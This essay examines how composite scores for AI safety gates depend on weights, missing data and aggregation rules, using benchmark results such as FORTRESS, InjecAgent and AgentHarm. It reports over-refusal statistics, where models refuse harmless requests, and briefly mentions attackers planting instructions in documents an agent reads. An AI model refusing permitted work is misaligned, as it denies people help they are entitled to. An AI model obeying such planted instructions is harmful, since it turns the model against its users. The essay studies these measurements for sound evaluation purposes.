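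The caps make each model's score independent of the other models, but they have to be set at the right values. A model that costs $0.50 or more per task gets no points for cost. In the tests where models used tools to search a code repository, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.91 per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro about $1.58, so both get zero. Another indicator divides a measure of accuracy by the total cost in dollars. Its cap is 100, but the best value in the published cost table is 0.042. Every model with known costs therefore gets practically nothing on this indicator, which carries 8 of the 80 weight points for a chief AI officer.

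Four of the twelve models had no cost data. SecLens leaves out missing indicators and divides by the weight that remains:

S = 100 × Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed only over the indicators that have results

Leaving out a missing test and averaging the rest is the same as assuming that the model would have scored its own average on that test. This favours any system that would have scored lower. System R, one of the invented examples, fails with an average of 79 when all four results are included. If nobody runs the biological misuse test, where R scores lowest, its average rises to 82 and it passes.

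So the threshold stays at the same number while the test behind it changes. With all its data, a model needs 40 of 80 weighted points for a C from the head of engineering. Without the cost indicator, which has a weight of 7, it needs 36.5 of 73. Three models without cost data took the tool-use tests, and the published weights show how much depends on the gap:

| Model | Published score, cost left out | Cost counted as zero | Cost counted as full marks |
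|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 54.1 (C) | 49.4 (D) | 58.1 (C) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 53.2 (C) | 48.5 (D) | 57.3 (C) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 50.6 (C) | 46.2 (D) | 54.9 (C) |

Zero is a harsh assumption, and counting costs would not hurt cheap models. Grok Code Fast 1 would keep its C if it cost less than about $0.28 per task.

The gap matters more for the chief AI officer. Qwen3-Coder-Plus gets a B with 63.7, but it is missing two indicators that depend on cost, including the one with the cap of 100. If it earned full marks for cost per task and, like the other models, almost nothing for accuracy per dollar, its score would be 59.6, a C. Halder and colleagues warn readers to consider the missing indicators when comparing these models.

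If a test result is missing, evaluators can calculate the composite score twice, once with zero for that test and once with full marks. If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the missing result can't change the decision. If they don't, as with a pass mark of 50 for the three models in the table, evaluators should run the test before deciding whether the model passes.

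## How much do the weights matter?

Weights matter little when the indicators rise and fall together, but a great deal when some rise as others fall. Safety indicators do both, so the choice of tests partly determines how much the weights affect whether a system passes.

### Where weights come from

Designers mostly get their weights in one of four ways. The simplest is to make them equal.

The second way to set weights is to ask experts, often by having each divide 100 points among the indicators. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) builds on such an exercise to score how 135 countries govern AI. It gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to civil society. The low weight for civil society partly reflects patchy data, so it doesn't mean the team thinks civil society matters one sixth as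 much as policy.

A third way is to derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the scored units out as much as possible. An indicator that everybody considers vital can then get a tiny weight because it is only weakly correlated with the others. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are hard to interpret, and that they were replaced with something simpler in an index of product market regulation.

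The fourth way is to estimate harm. If a one-point drop on cyber misuse causes as much expected damage as a four-point drop on honesty, the weights should be 4 to 1. This is the best justified of the four because it bases the weights on something outside the formula. But it needs damage estimates that hardly anybody has, particularly for catastrophes that haven't happened.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

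The harm example works because the weights in a linear score set the rate at which a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. If indicator i loses a point, indicator j has to gain wᵢ/wⱼ points to keep the total unchanged. With weights of 40% and 20%, it takes a two-point gain on the second indicator to offset a one-point loss on the first. This rate applies to normalised points, so the rate in raw points also depends on how each indicator is scaled. When min-max scaling stretched an 11-point range in honesty and a 42-point range in conduct to the same length, equal weights made one raw point of honesty count as much as 3.8 raw points of conduct.

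People usually read weights as statements of importance. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with this reading using the example of a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administration, giving each a third of the weight. She then uses the squared correlation to check how strongly each indicator is related to the total.

Suppose first that the three indicators are uncorrelated, but publications vary more between professors, with a variance of 7 against 1 for each of the others. The variance of the total is (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. Publications have a covariance of 7/3 with the total, so their squared correlation with it is (7/3)²/7 = 0.778. The paper gives 0.016 each for teaching and administration, but this is a slip, because the same calculation gives (1/3)²/1 = 0.111, and the three figures must add up to 1 when the indicators are uncorrelated. Even with the corrected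 figure, publications are seven times as influential as teaching, although both have the same weight.

The dean can fix this by giving all three indicators the same variance. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither, the squared correlations with the total become 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the other two. Professors who do well at teaching also tend to do well at administration, so the total counts what those two indicators have in common twice. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, even though the formula weights them equally.

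### What happened in six real indices

Paruolo and colleagues measure effective weight with what they call the main effect. In the notation used here, with S as the composite score, it is

Mᵢ = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S)

The main effect of indicator i is the share of the variance in composite scores that would disappear, on average, if every unit had the same result on i. To calculate it, we average the composite scores of all units with the same result on i, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance. When the relationship between the indicator and the composite is a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation from the dean's example. Main effects can add up to more than 1 when indicators overlap, so they are useful for comparing indicators but don't divide the total variance into separate shares.

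The last column of the table gives the largest mismatch in each index. To calculate it, the researchers divide each indicator's weight and main effect by those of the most heavily weighted indicator, and take the biggest gap between the two ratios. Zero would mean every indicator has the relative importance its weight suggests.

| Index | Nominal weights | Main effects | Largest mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
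| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10% or 20% on each of six indicators | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Staff-student ratio 20%, recruiters' opinions 10% | 0.21 and 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per head 33%, school enrolment 11% | 0.84 and 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | 33% on each of three parts | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | 20% on each of five parts | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 |
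| Sustainable Society Index | Use of resources 29%, "sustainable world" 29% | 0.64 and 0.06 | 0.91 |

In the Times Higher Education ranking, recruiters' opinions had half the weight of the staff-student ratio but more than twice its effect. The Sustainable Society Index did worst because some of its components are negatively correlated, with correlations as low as −0.62, and partly cancel each other out.

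Changing the weights often can't give each indicator its declared importance. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would do this in five indices. In four of them, at least one weight would have had to be negative, which would reward a bad result. In the fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, "sustainable world" would need a weight of 41% instead of 29%.

### The case that weights hardly matter

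There is an older and quite respectable view that all this fuss about weights is misplaced. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that, with enough positively correlated variables, almost any two weightings give nearly the same result. The reason is easy to see if all k indicators have the same spread and every pair correlates at r. The correlation between composites with weights wᵢ and vᵢ is then

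[r + (1 − r) Σ wᵢvᵢ] / √([r + (1 − r) Σ wᵢ²] × [r + (1 − r) Σ vᵢ²])

With many indicators, each weight is small and the sums of products of weights shrink towards zero. The correlation between two composites then approaches r divided by r, which is 1, where r is the correlation between indicators. Suppose there are 20 indicators with r = 0.5, and one designer gives double weight to the first ten while another gives it to the last ten. Their composites correlate at 0.99, compared with 0.93 for the same disagreement over only two indicators. Adding indicators has this effect only if they are positively correlated. If r is zero, the two composites correlate at 0.80 whether there are two indicators or 20.

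Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much predictive accuracy is lost by using equal weights. If the best weights for k uncorrelated predictors are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.5 is used for all of them, Wainer gives the expected loss as less than k/96 of the variance. The proof omits a division by the width of the interval, and the correct figure is k/48, or about 6% with three predictors. That loss is still modest, and weights estimated from a small sample can easily predict worse than equal weights.

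The evidence from practice is stronger than the theorem. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares human judges with formulas in five studies. In one, graduate students predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Formulas that weighted each fact in the right direction but by a random amount averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, and the best possible weights, chosen with hindsight, reached 0.69. Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which facts to consider but bad at combining them.

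This argument is worth taking seriously for safety gates. It suggests that a committee that reads eight test results and forms an impression may well do worse than a crude sum of those results, and that time is better spent finding better tests than arguing over whether a weight should be 20% or 25%.

But Dawes needed an outcome, such as grades, to compare the predictions with. A safety gate rarely has one, because nobody knows how much harm the rejected systems would have done. Without an outcome, people who use equal weights can also favor one factor without noticing. In an example from Dawes, the Denver police picked a new bullet by giving equal weight to stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The experts' ratings on the last two were almost perfectly correlated, so in effect two thirds of the weight went to one factor, as in the dean's second case. The weights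 did no harm here, because the new bullet was better than the old one on all three counts.

Critics at the time objected that a correlation doesn't measure the consequences of misclassifying somebody. Dawes answered that most social decisions are comparative. For example, a university with k places wants the best k applicants. The title of *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) limits the claim to the same kind of decision. A safety gate has no fixed number of places, so it can pass every system or none.

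### What a high correlation means at a gate

Even with a fixed number of places, a high correlation leaves more disagreement than one might expect. Picture the systems as points in a round cloud. Each weighting draws a straight line through the centre and passes the points on one side. Two lines at an angle θ disagree about the points in the two wedges between them. For normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, cos θ = ρ, so the share of systems on which two weightings disagree is

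arccos(ρ) / π

when each threshold is at the median. At ρ = 0.95 this comes to 10% of all systems. At 0.99 it is still 4.5%, and at 0.80 it is 20%.

A strict gate lowers the share of all systems on which the two weightings disagree, but not the share of passing systems that would fail under the other weighting. The second share matters more to a regulator who sees only the list of approved systems. If only the top tenth pass and ρ is 0.95, the weightings disagree on about 4.4% of all systems, but 22% of those that pass under one weighting fail under the other.

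This also assumes that the threshold moves with the scores. In a real gate, the threshold usually stays fixed, for example at 80, and a new weighting can raise or lower most systems' scores at once, as happened with the hospital stars.

A defender of Wilks could reply that the systems that pass under one weighting and fail under the other are mostly near the threshold under both, so it matters little whether they pass. That is right if the composite score measures risk well. It is less reassuring if one system near the threshold has four middling results and another, like system Q, has three excellent results and a 44.

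### How safety indicators correlate

How much the weights matter therefore depends on whether safety tests behave like the indicators in Wilks's theorem. In 2024, many appeared to. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. If every indicator in a score mostly tracks capability, the weights hardly matter. That is worrying, because the gate then mostly lets through the more capable models.

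Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. In these newer data, benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. Within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between pairs of benchmarks are often near zero or negative. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour are more strongly related to capability than to each other, and the relation to capability is negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are also strongly negatively related.

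Scoring methods can also affect effective weights. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks and found that a shared language-model judge predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. A designer who combines three tests scored by language models with one multiple-choice test may therefore give the judges' scoring tendencies more weight than intended.

Low correlations don't make the tests bad. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that needn't correlate. A safety score can also combine parts like these, but the less they correlate, the more the total depends on the weights someone chose.

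*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports correlations for particular pairs. On eight benchmarks, a single underlying factor explains only 47% of the differences in ability between models, and three factors explain 77%. The table below applies some of these correlations to a hypothetical score with two indicators of equal spread, which one designer weights 2 to 1 and another 1 to 2, with the threshold at the median. The middle row comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared tests of AI agents.

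| Pair of indicators | Correlation between them | Correlation between the two composites | Systems that change result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both on refusing harmful requests | 0.89 | 0.99 | 5% |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC, on harmful and health-related requests | 0.58 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Median pair of agent-safety measures | 0.22 | 0.87 | 17% |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness, two of the three factors | 0.01 | 0.80 | 20% |
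| A refusal benchmark and OR-Bench-Hard, on answering harmless requests | −0.77 | 0.08 | 48% |

In the last row, the two designers agree about as often as they would by chance. Their weights differ widely, and smaller differences change fewer results. But if the two rates in the Artificial Analysis index were as strongly opposed as in that row, raising the weight on refusal from 0.6 to 0.75 would still change the result for about 14% of models. Paruolo and colleagues advise against adding up parts that involve important trade-offs, and there is a clear trade-off between refusal and helpfulness.

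Wang and colleagues published enough results to try this out on real models. They tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks:

- R-Judge, on whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in stored records of agents at work
- InjecAgent, on whether an agent ignores instructions that an attacker has planted in what it reads
- AgentHarm, on whether an agent declines to carry out harmful tasks

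Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but second to last on InjecAgent. On R-Judge, it labeled almost every record unsafe and judged only 4% of the harmless ones correctly.

A score with half its weight on InjecAgent and a quarter on each of the other two benchmarks correlates at 0.77 with a score that gives AgentHarm the half weight instead. Both use balanced accuracy for R-Judge. If the best nine models pass, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano pass only under the first score, and Nova-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash only under the second. The choice of score therefore changes four of 18 results, or 22%, as the formula predicts. With a fixed pass mark of 0.69, six results change, because eleven models pass under the first score and only seven under the second.

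The correlations are unreliable when calculated from few models. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, AgentHarm and recognising harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Effective weights calculated from a dozen models may be just as unreliable.

### A published grade under other weights

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades language models from A to D, with cutoffs at 80, 65 and 50. The text describes four equally weighted dimensions, but the table online in June has results for only three of them across its 17 models. According to the individual certificates, these are human rights, resistance to sociopolitical harms such as propaganda, and resistance to authoritarianism. The published totals match a plain average of these three, without the fourth dimension,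 historical revisionism.

DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale has 50, 78 and 67. The average is 65, exactly the line for a B. Moving the weight on human rights from a third to 40%, with 30% on each of the others, brings the total to 63.5 and the grade to C. Three other models are also close enough to a line for such a change to matter:

| Model | Equal weights | 40/30/30% | 30/40/30% | 30/30/40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
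| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.7 (A) | 80.0 (A) | 82.6 (A) | 79.4 (A or B) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0 (B) | 78.2 (B) | 81.1 (A) | 77.7 (B) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.3 (B) | 64.5 (B or C) | 68.4 (B) | 66.1 (B) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 65.0 (B) | 63.5 (C) | 66.3 (B) | 65.2 (B) |

The weights are listed in the order human rights, sociopolitical harm, authoritarianism. EuroSafeAI's scale has nothing between 79 and 80, so I assumed that it rounds the total before assigning a grade. Two cells are undetermined because the published results are rounded. The other 13 models keep the same grade under all four weightings, so these modest changes don't affect most of the grades in the table.

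The missing column affects the grade far more. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) for the ordinary DeepSeek V3.2 lists historical revisionism as "undefined" and the total as "NaN" ("not a number"), and gives the model a D. The table averages the three remaining results and gives the same model 73 and a B.

In April the historical revisionism column still had scores in it, and it dominated the index. EuroSafeAI then listed 14 models, of which eight scored between 0 and 2.3 on historical revisionism and the other six between 47 and 97. The other three dimensions varied much less. Historical revisionism had a nominal weight of 25%, but its squared correlation with the total was 0.85, compared with 0.30 for sociopolitical harm, 0.18 for human rights and 0.06 for authoritarianism. This closely matches the dean's first case. EuroSafeAI calls its data preliminary, and the gap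 between the two groups of models might come from a fault in the test. Leaving the column out of the April table would have changed the grades of nine of the 14 models, and five of those nine, including GPT-5-Codex, would have gone from C to A.

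## Can a strong result on one hazard make up for a failure on another?

A weighted average allows a strong result on one hazard to make up for a failure on another. The invented system Q, for example, passes with an average of 82 despite scoring 44 for conduct as an agent. Other aggregation rules limit or prevent this. The right rule depends mainly on whether the harms behind the scores add up and whether anybody is looking for the weakest point.

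Real models can be as uneven as Q. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored models in ten domains. The six best had average safety scores above 83%, but none gave safe answers more than half the time on privacy and impersonation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in longer conversations. GLM-4-9B averaged 0.61 across all the risk mechanisms tested, but −0.85 on its two weakest.

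### From the average to the minimum

The usual rules belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M = (Σ wᵢxᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The arithmetic mean has p = 1, the geometric mean is the limit at p = 0, the harmonic mean has p = −1, and the minimum is the limit as p goes to minus infinity. As p falls, low results count for more. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate of exchange that each value of p implies. If indicator j loses a point, indicator k has to gain about (wⱼ/wₖ)(xₖ/xⱼ)^(1−p) points to keep the composite score unchanged. If Q loses a point on conduct, it has to gain about one point on protection against biological misuse under the arithmetic mean, 2.2 under the geometric mean and 4.9 under the harmonic mean, while no gain is enough under the minimum.

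The table applies these rules to the three invented systems, with equal weights and a threshold of 80. The last two columns show how low a system can score on one indicator and still pass if it gets full marks on all the others.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Lowest passing result, 4 indicators | Lowest passing result, 10 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81.0 (pass) | 82.0 (pass) | 79.0 (fail) | 20 | 0 |
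| Geometric mean | 81.0 (pass) | 78.2 (fail) | 78.6 (fail) | 41 | 11 |
| Harmonic mean | 81.0 (pass) | 73.5 (fail) | 78.2 (fail) | 50 | 29 |
| Minimum | 79 (fail) | 44 (fail) | 70 (fail) | 80 | 80 |

Every rule therefore sets an implicit floor, the lowest score a system can get on one test and still pass. Under every rule except the minimum, this floor drops as designers add tests. With ten tests and an arithmetic mean, a system can score 0 on two of them and still pass.

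The geometric mean is a popular compromise that gives developers a reason to work on their weakest result. Ten more points on conduct would add 4.1 points to Q's geometric mean but only 2.5 to its arithmetic mean. However, the geometric mean can't replace a floor, because Q would pass with a 49 on conduct. Whether a system passes also depends on where the scale starts. If evaluators report the same results on a scale from 100 to 200 and move the threshold to 180, Q's geometric mean is 180.5 and it passes.

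The choice of aggregation rule matters most for systems that do well on some hazards and badly on others. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries, most methods gave similar rankings, differing mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles. In the OECD handbook's example index of technological achievement in 23 countries, Korea drops from fifth to sixteenth when a geometric mean replaces the arithmetic mean.

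### Vetoes and outranking

A floor of 60 on each indicator would stop Q even under the arithmetic mean, while P would still pass.

MCDA has a more elaborate version called outranking. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on enough of the criteria and not unacceptably worse on any. The best-known outranking methods are the ELECTRE family. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, describe ELECTRE TRI, which compares each option with a fixed profile and sorts it as acceptable or unacceptable. That makes it a gate. In its simplest form, it would treat the invented systems like this:

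1. The designer sets a profile, here 80 on every indicator, and a margin for small shortfalls, here one point.
2. The evaluator adds up the weights of the indicators on which the system matches the profile. P gets 100%, Q 75% and R 50%.
3. The evaluator compares this sum with a required majority, here 60%. P and Q have enough support, and R doesn't.
4. The evaluator checks for a veto, here any shortfall of more than 20 points. Q's 44 is 36 points below the profile, so Q fails.

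Against a fixed profile, this veto is a minimum score of 60. The method differs from an average in how it counts support. R's 88 on honesty counts no more than an 80 would, so a surplus there can't make up for a shortfall elsewhere. But the required majority is also a debatable choice, and R would pass if that majority were set at 50%.

ELECTRE III makes the veto gradual. Opposition d rises from 0 at a tolerable shortfall to 1 at the veto threshold. If only one indicator's opposition exceeds the support c, the credibility of the claim that the system matches the profile is

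σ = c × (1 − d) / (1 − c)

Suppose opposition to Q starts at a shortfall of 5 points. With a veto threshold of 45 points, σ is 0.68, above the required 0.6, so Q passes. Lowering the threshold to 40 points reduces σ to 0.34, and Q fails. The gradual veto avoids a sudden cut-off at one score, but Q's result depends on a threshold that few people could defend to within five points.

Munda and Nardo's non-compensatory index, described in the OECD handbook, has no veto. It first compares the systems in pairs, giving each system the weights of the indicators on which it does better and splitting the weight where they tie. With equal weights, Q beats both P and R by 0.75 to 0.25, and P and R tie. The method then scores every possible ranking by adding up the pairwise weights that support it, and picks the ranking with the highest total. Two rankings tie for the highest total, and Q comes first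 in both.

Although this method is called non-compensatory, it ranks the system with the 44 first, and would still do so if the 44 were a 0. Because it ignores the size of every difference, a big win can't offset several small losses, but a disastrous loss also counts the same as a narrow one. da Silva Vieira and colleagues make the same point about this kind of method in general. Even a method called non-compensatory needs an actual floor or veto if it is used for a safety gate.

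### The case against compensation

The argument for refusing to let Q pass has three premises:

1. Harm comes through the weakest point, because an attacker looks for it or an accident happens there.
2. Nobody can undo the most severe harms.
3. Strength on other hazards does nothing to prevent them.

If all three are true, a 97 on biological misuse is no reason to accept a 44 on conduct.

There is good evidence that attackers benefit from choosing which model to attack. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 500 prompts in which experts had disguised requests for help with weapons, political violence or crime. On a scale from 0 to 100, the worst model's answers averaged 78 for harmfulness. An attacker who picked the most compliant model for each prompt would have reached 89. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers still get past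 safeguards at a high rate, although developers have made those safeguards more robust.

But this supports the weakest-point premise better within one hazard than between hazards. Somebody who wants to spread a disease will try every way around the biological safeguards, but a thief after bank details gains nothing if those safeguards are weak. The worst result matters most if one attacker can cause the same damage through any of several hazards, but if different people pursue different hazards, the harms from all the weaknesses add up.

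Whether a strong result on one hazard can make up for a failure on another depends on how an attack works. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) distinguish steps that must all succeed from alternative routes. If an attack needs three steps and each works half the time, it succeeds in 12.5% of attempts. Cutting the chance of one step to 5% lowers this to 1.25%, so a strong safeguard on that step makes up for weak ones on the others. With alternative routes, a strong safeguard on one route doesn't protect the others. If phishing gets an attacker in 40% of the time and a software flaw 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 58%. Perfect protection against phishing would still leave a 30% chance of getting in through the software flaw.

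It makes sense to let a strong result offset a weak one when both measure layers of defence against the same attack, as long as the layers don't fail together. Biological misuse and honesty aren't steps in the same attack, so there is much less reason to let a strong result on one offset a failure on the other.

Even if all three premises hold, they support setting a floor for each hazard rather than using the lowest hazard score as the overall score. Using the lowest score would rate a system with one 70 and three 100s the same as a system with four 70s, although the second has more ways to cause harm.

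### The case for adding

The best defence of adding replaces scores with expected harm. For each way in which an AI system could contribute to an attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year, N, by the chance of success, P, and the harm per success, h. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the rest:

added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

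The factors are actual frequencies, probabilities and damages, unlike the 1-to-10 risk ratings that engineers sometimes multiply. If every hazard is measured in the same unit, such as dollars per year, the sum is the total expected damage, and there seems to be little reason to prefer another rule.

Taking the minimum can then rank systems wrongly. Suppose one system adds $50 million of expected damage through one kind of attack and none through nine others, while a second system adds $40 million through each of the ten. A rule based only on the worst hazard ranks the second system as safer, although it adds $400 million of expected damage in total, eight times as much as the first.

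A sum of harms also handles Q better than an average of scores does. Requiring an average of 80 over four indicators allows a total shortfall of 80 points. Q falls short by 72: 3, 5 and 8 on its strong indicators and 56 on conduct. Shortfalls add up as harms do, but a failure on one indicator can add at most 100 points, however bad its consequences. Expected harm has no such cap, so one dangerous hazard can use up the whole allowance, and good results on other hazards can't restore it. Q therefore passes at least as much because the scale is capped as because the scores are added.

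The numbers are hard to get, as they are for weights based on harm. Researchers have started to link test results to damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to make it possible to say, for example, that a model above a certain benchmark score will probably cause more than $1 billion of damage a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine models of cyberattacks and notes significant uncertainty.

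Cybercrime damage is easier to estimate than damage from biological weapons because there are many incidents to count. Even so, Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose their success rates and other parameters for illustration. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any numerical limit. A sum that included a guess about pandemics would depend mostly on that guess.

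People also disagree about values in ways that better data wouldn't settle. Expected harm treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths the same as 100 certain deaths. Someone who thinks society should give extra weight to avoiding catastrophes will want a separate limit on catastrophic risk, even if every estimate is right.

### Misuse and everyday errors

The argument against letting strong results elsewhere offset a failure is strong for biological misuse. Attackers search for weaknesses, the worst outcomes are irreversible, and a system's honesty or good conduct elsewhere doesn't protect the victims. Nobody can estimate the expected harm with any confidence, so a separate minimum score is the better choice. The argument is more mixed for cybercrime. Ordinary fraud causes many losses that insurers can handle, so adding them up is reasonable, but an attack on a power grid is closer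 to the biological case.

The argument mostly fails for everyday errors. Suppose a shop's chatbot gets 3% of 10,000 questions about opening hours wrong and 5% of 200 questions about refunds. If the shop uses the minimum score, it will focus on refunds, where the chatbot makes 10 mistakes, rather than opening hours, where it makes 300. Customers don't search for the chatbot's weakest subject, the shop can correct most mistakes, and fewer mistakes on one subject make up for more on another. An average weighted by frequency and cost is the right measure here, unless a refund mistake costs more than 30 times as much as one about opening hours.

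Q's weakness is between these two cases, because whether its score of 44 is disqualifying may depend on the deployment. If a person approves each action, poor conduct as an agent is mostly a nuisance. If Q runs unattended and can delete a database, some of its mistakes will be permanent, and attackers can plant instructions in the documents it reads.

### Refusing too much and too little

The hardest trade-off is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because it means weighing rare but severe harms against frequent, mostly minor ones. A model that helps someone build a bomb may contribute to deaths, while one that won't explain to a chemistry student how bombs work wastes some of the student's time. But the second model may refuse thousands of people, including some who work on protection against bombs.

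FORTRESS reports risk and over-refusal separately. It pairs each disguised harmful prompt with a harmless one. For example, a request to plan a modern version of a famous robbery is paired with a request to recount the original. The risk score is the average harmfulness of a model's answers to the harmful prompts, and the over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Lower is better for both, so I subtracted each score from 100 before averaging. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the results in the table are out of date, but they still show what a composite score would do.

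| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Composite, equal weights | Composite, 70% on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 | 60.7 | 45.2 |
| A program that refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 70.0 |

With 70% of the weight on risk, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes o1, and a program that refuses everything beats two of the four models. Equal weights avoid that, but Gemini 2.5 Pro then gets 66 points despite its harmful answers.

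People who publish two scores still have to decide how to use them. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) page shows scores for risk and over-refusal but ranks models by risk alone, which gives over-refusal a weight of zero. In September 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 tied for first place, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21% of harmless prompts and o3 refused 7%.

Expected harm at least makes the trade-off explicit. Switching from o1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers the risk score by 7.6 points and raises over-refusal by 16.6 points. FORTRESS has one harmless prompt for each harmful one, but real users presumably send far more harmless ones. If there are 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, the switch causes about 2,200 more needless refusals for each fully harmful answer it prevents. That may be acceptable when the harmful answers are instructions for making nerve agents,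 but surely not when they are tips on cheating at cards.

A single risk score can have the same problem. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to Korean and to newer models. It scores over-refusal separately to avoid rewarding blanket refusal, and weights each kind of harmful content 1, 2 or 3 by severity. Suppose a set of grading questions has one item of weight 3 and four of weight 1. An answer that reveals only the most dangerous item gets a risk score of 3/7, or 43%, while one that reveals the four lesser items gets 57%. Yet the paper describes a disclosure at weight 3 as a catastrophic breach or a direct instruction for mass harm.

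Developers may not always have to choose between reducing needless refusals and reducing harmful answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two across 21 models. Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both, with 0.8% needless refusals against 11.1%, and 0.16% harmful answers against 0.30%. However, several models in that study gave almost no harmful answers, which makes a correlation hard to detect, and Knight and colleagues did find a trade-off on their harder prompts. Still, evaluators can first set aside any model that does worse than another on both measures. Only the remaining models require a judgement about how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and a limit on each measure restricts how far a good result on one can make up for a bad result on the other.

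### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

One way to avoid exchange rates between hazards is to combine rankings instead of scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show why this can't fully work. They treat AI models as candidates and tests as voters, and apply a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tests and three models, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

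- No single test dictates the overall order.
- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

In practice, the condition that usually fails is that the order of two models shouldn't depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, in which the first two models each win 10 of their 18 pairwise comparisons and tie for first place. After they add a fourth model that loses to the second on every test, the second model has 19 wins and the first has 16 (the paper says 17, but its rankings give 16). The second model now leads, although each test still ranks the original three models as before.

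Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for ranking problems in 57 exams taken by 23 language models. In 44 of the exams, adding a model could reverse the order of two others under a rule that averages ranks. Comparing models in pairs by majority vote avoids that problem but can produce cycles. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three measures. The researchers found cycles like this in 51 exams. Because they were searching for cycles, this result shows that cycles are easy to find, not that most comparisons contain one.

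*Beyond Arrow* mainly shows when majority voting avoids this problem. Majority voting gives a consistent order if, for example, any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models. It also does so with an odd number of measures if the models can be arranged in a line, such as from small to large, so that results on each measure peak at one point and get steadily worse on either side. In groups of three to five models, majority voting gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

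Combining rankings works best when the tests largely agree, but the weights hardly matter then anyway. Zhang and Hardt found in 18 benchmarks that the more the tests disagreed, the more the overall ranking changed after trivial alterations. Safety tests often disagree, so designers who combine their rankings still have to choose which hazards to prioritize.

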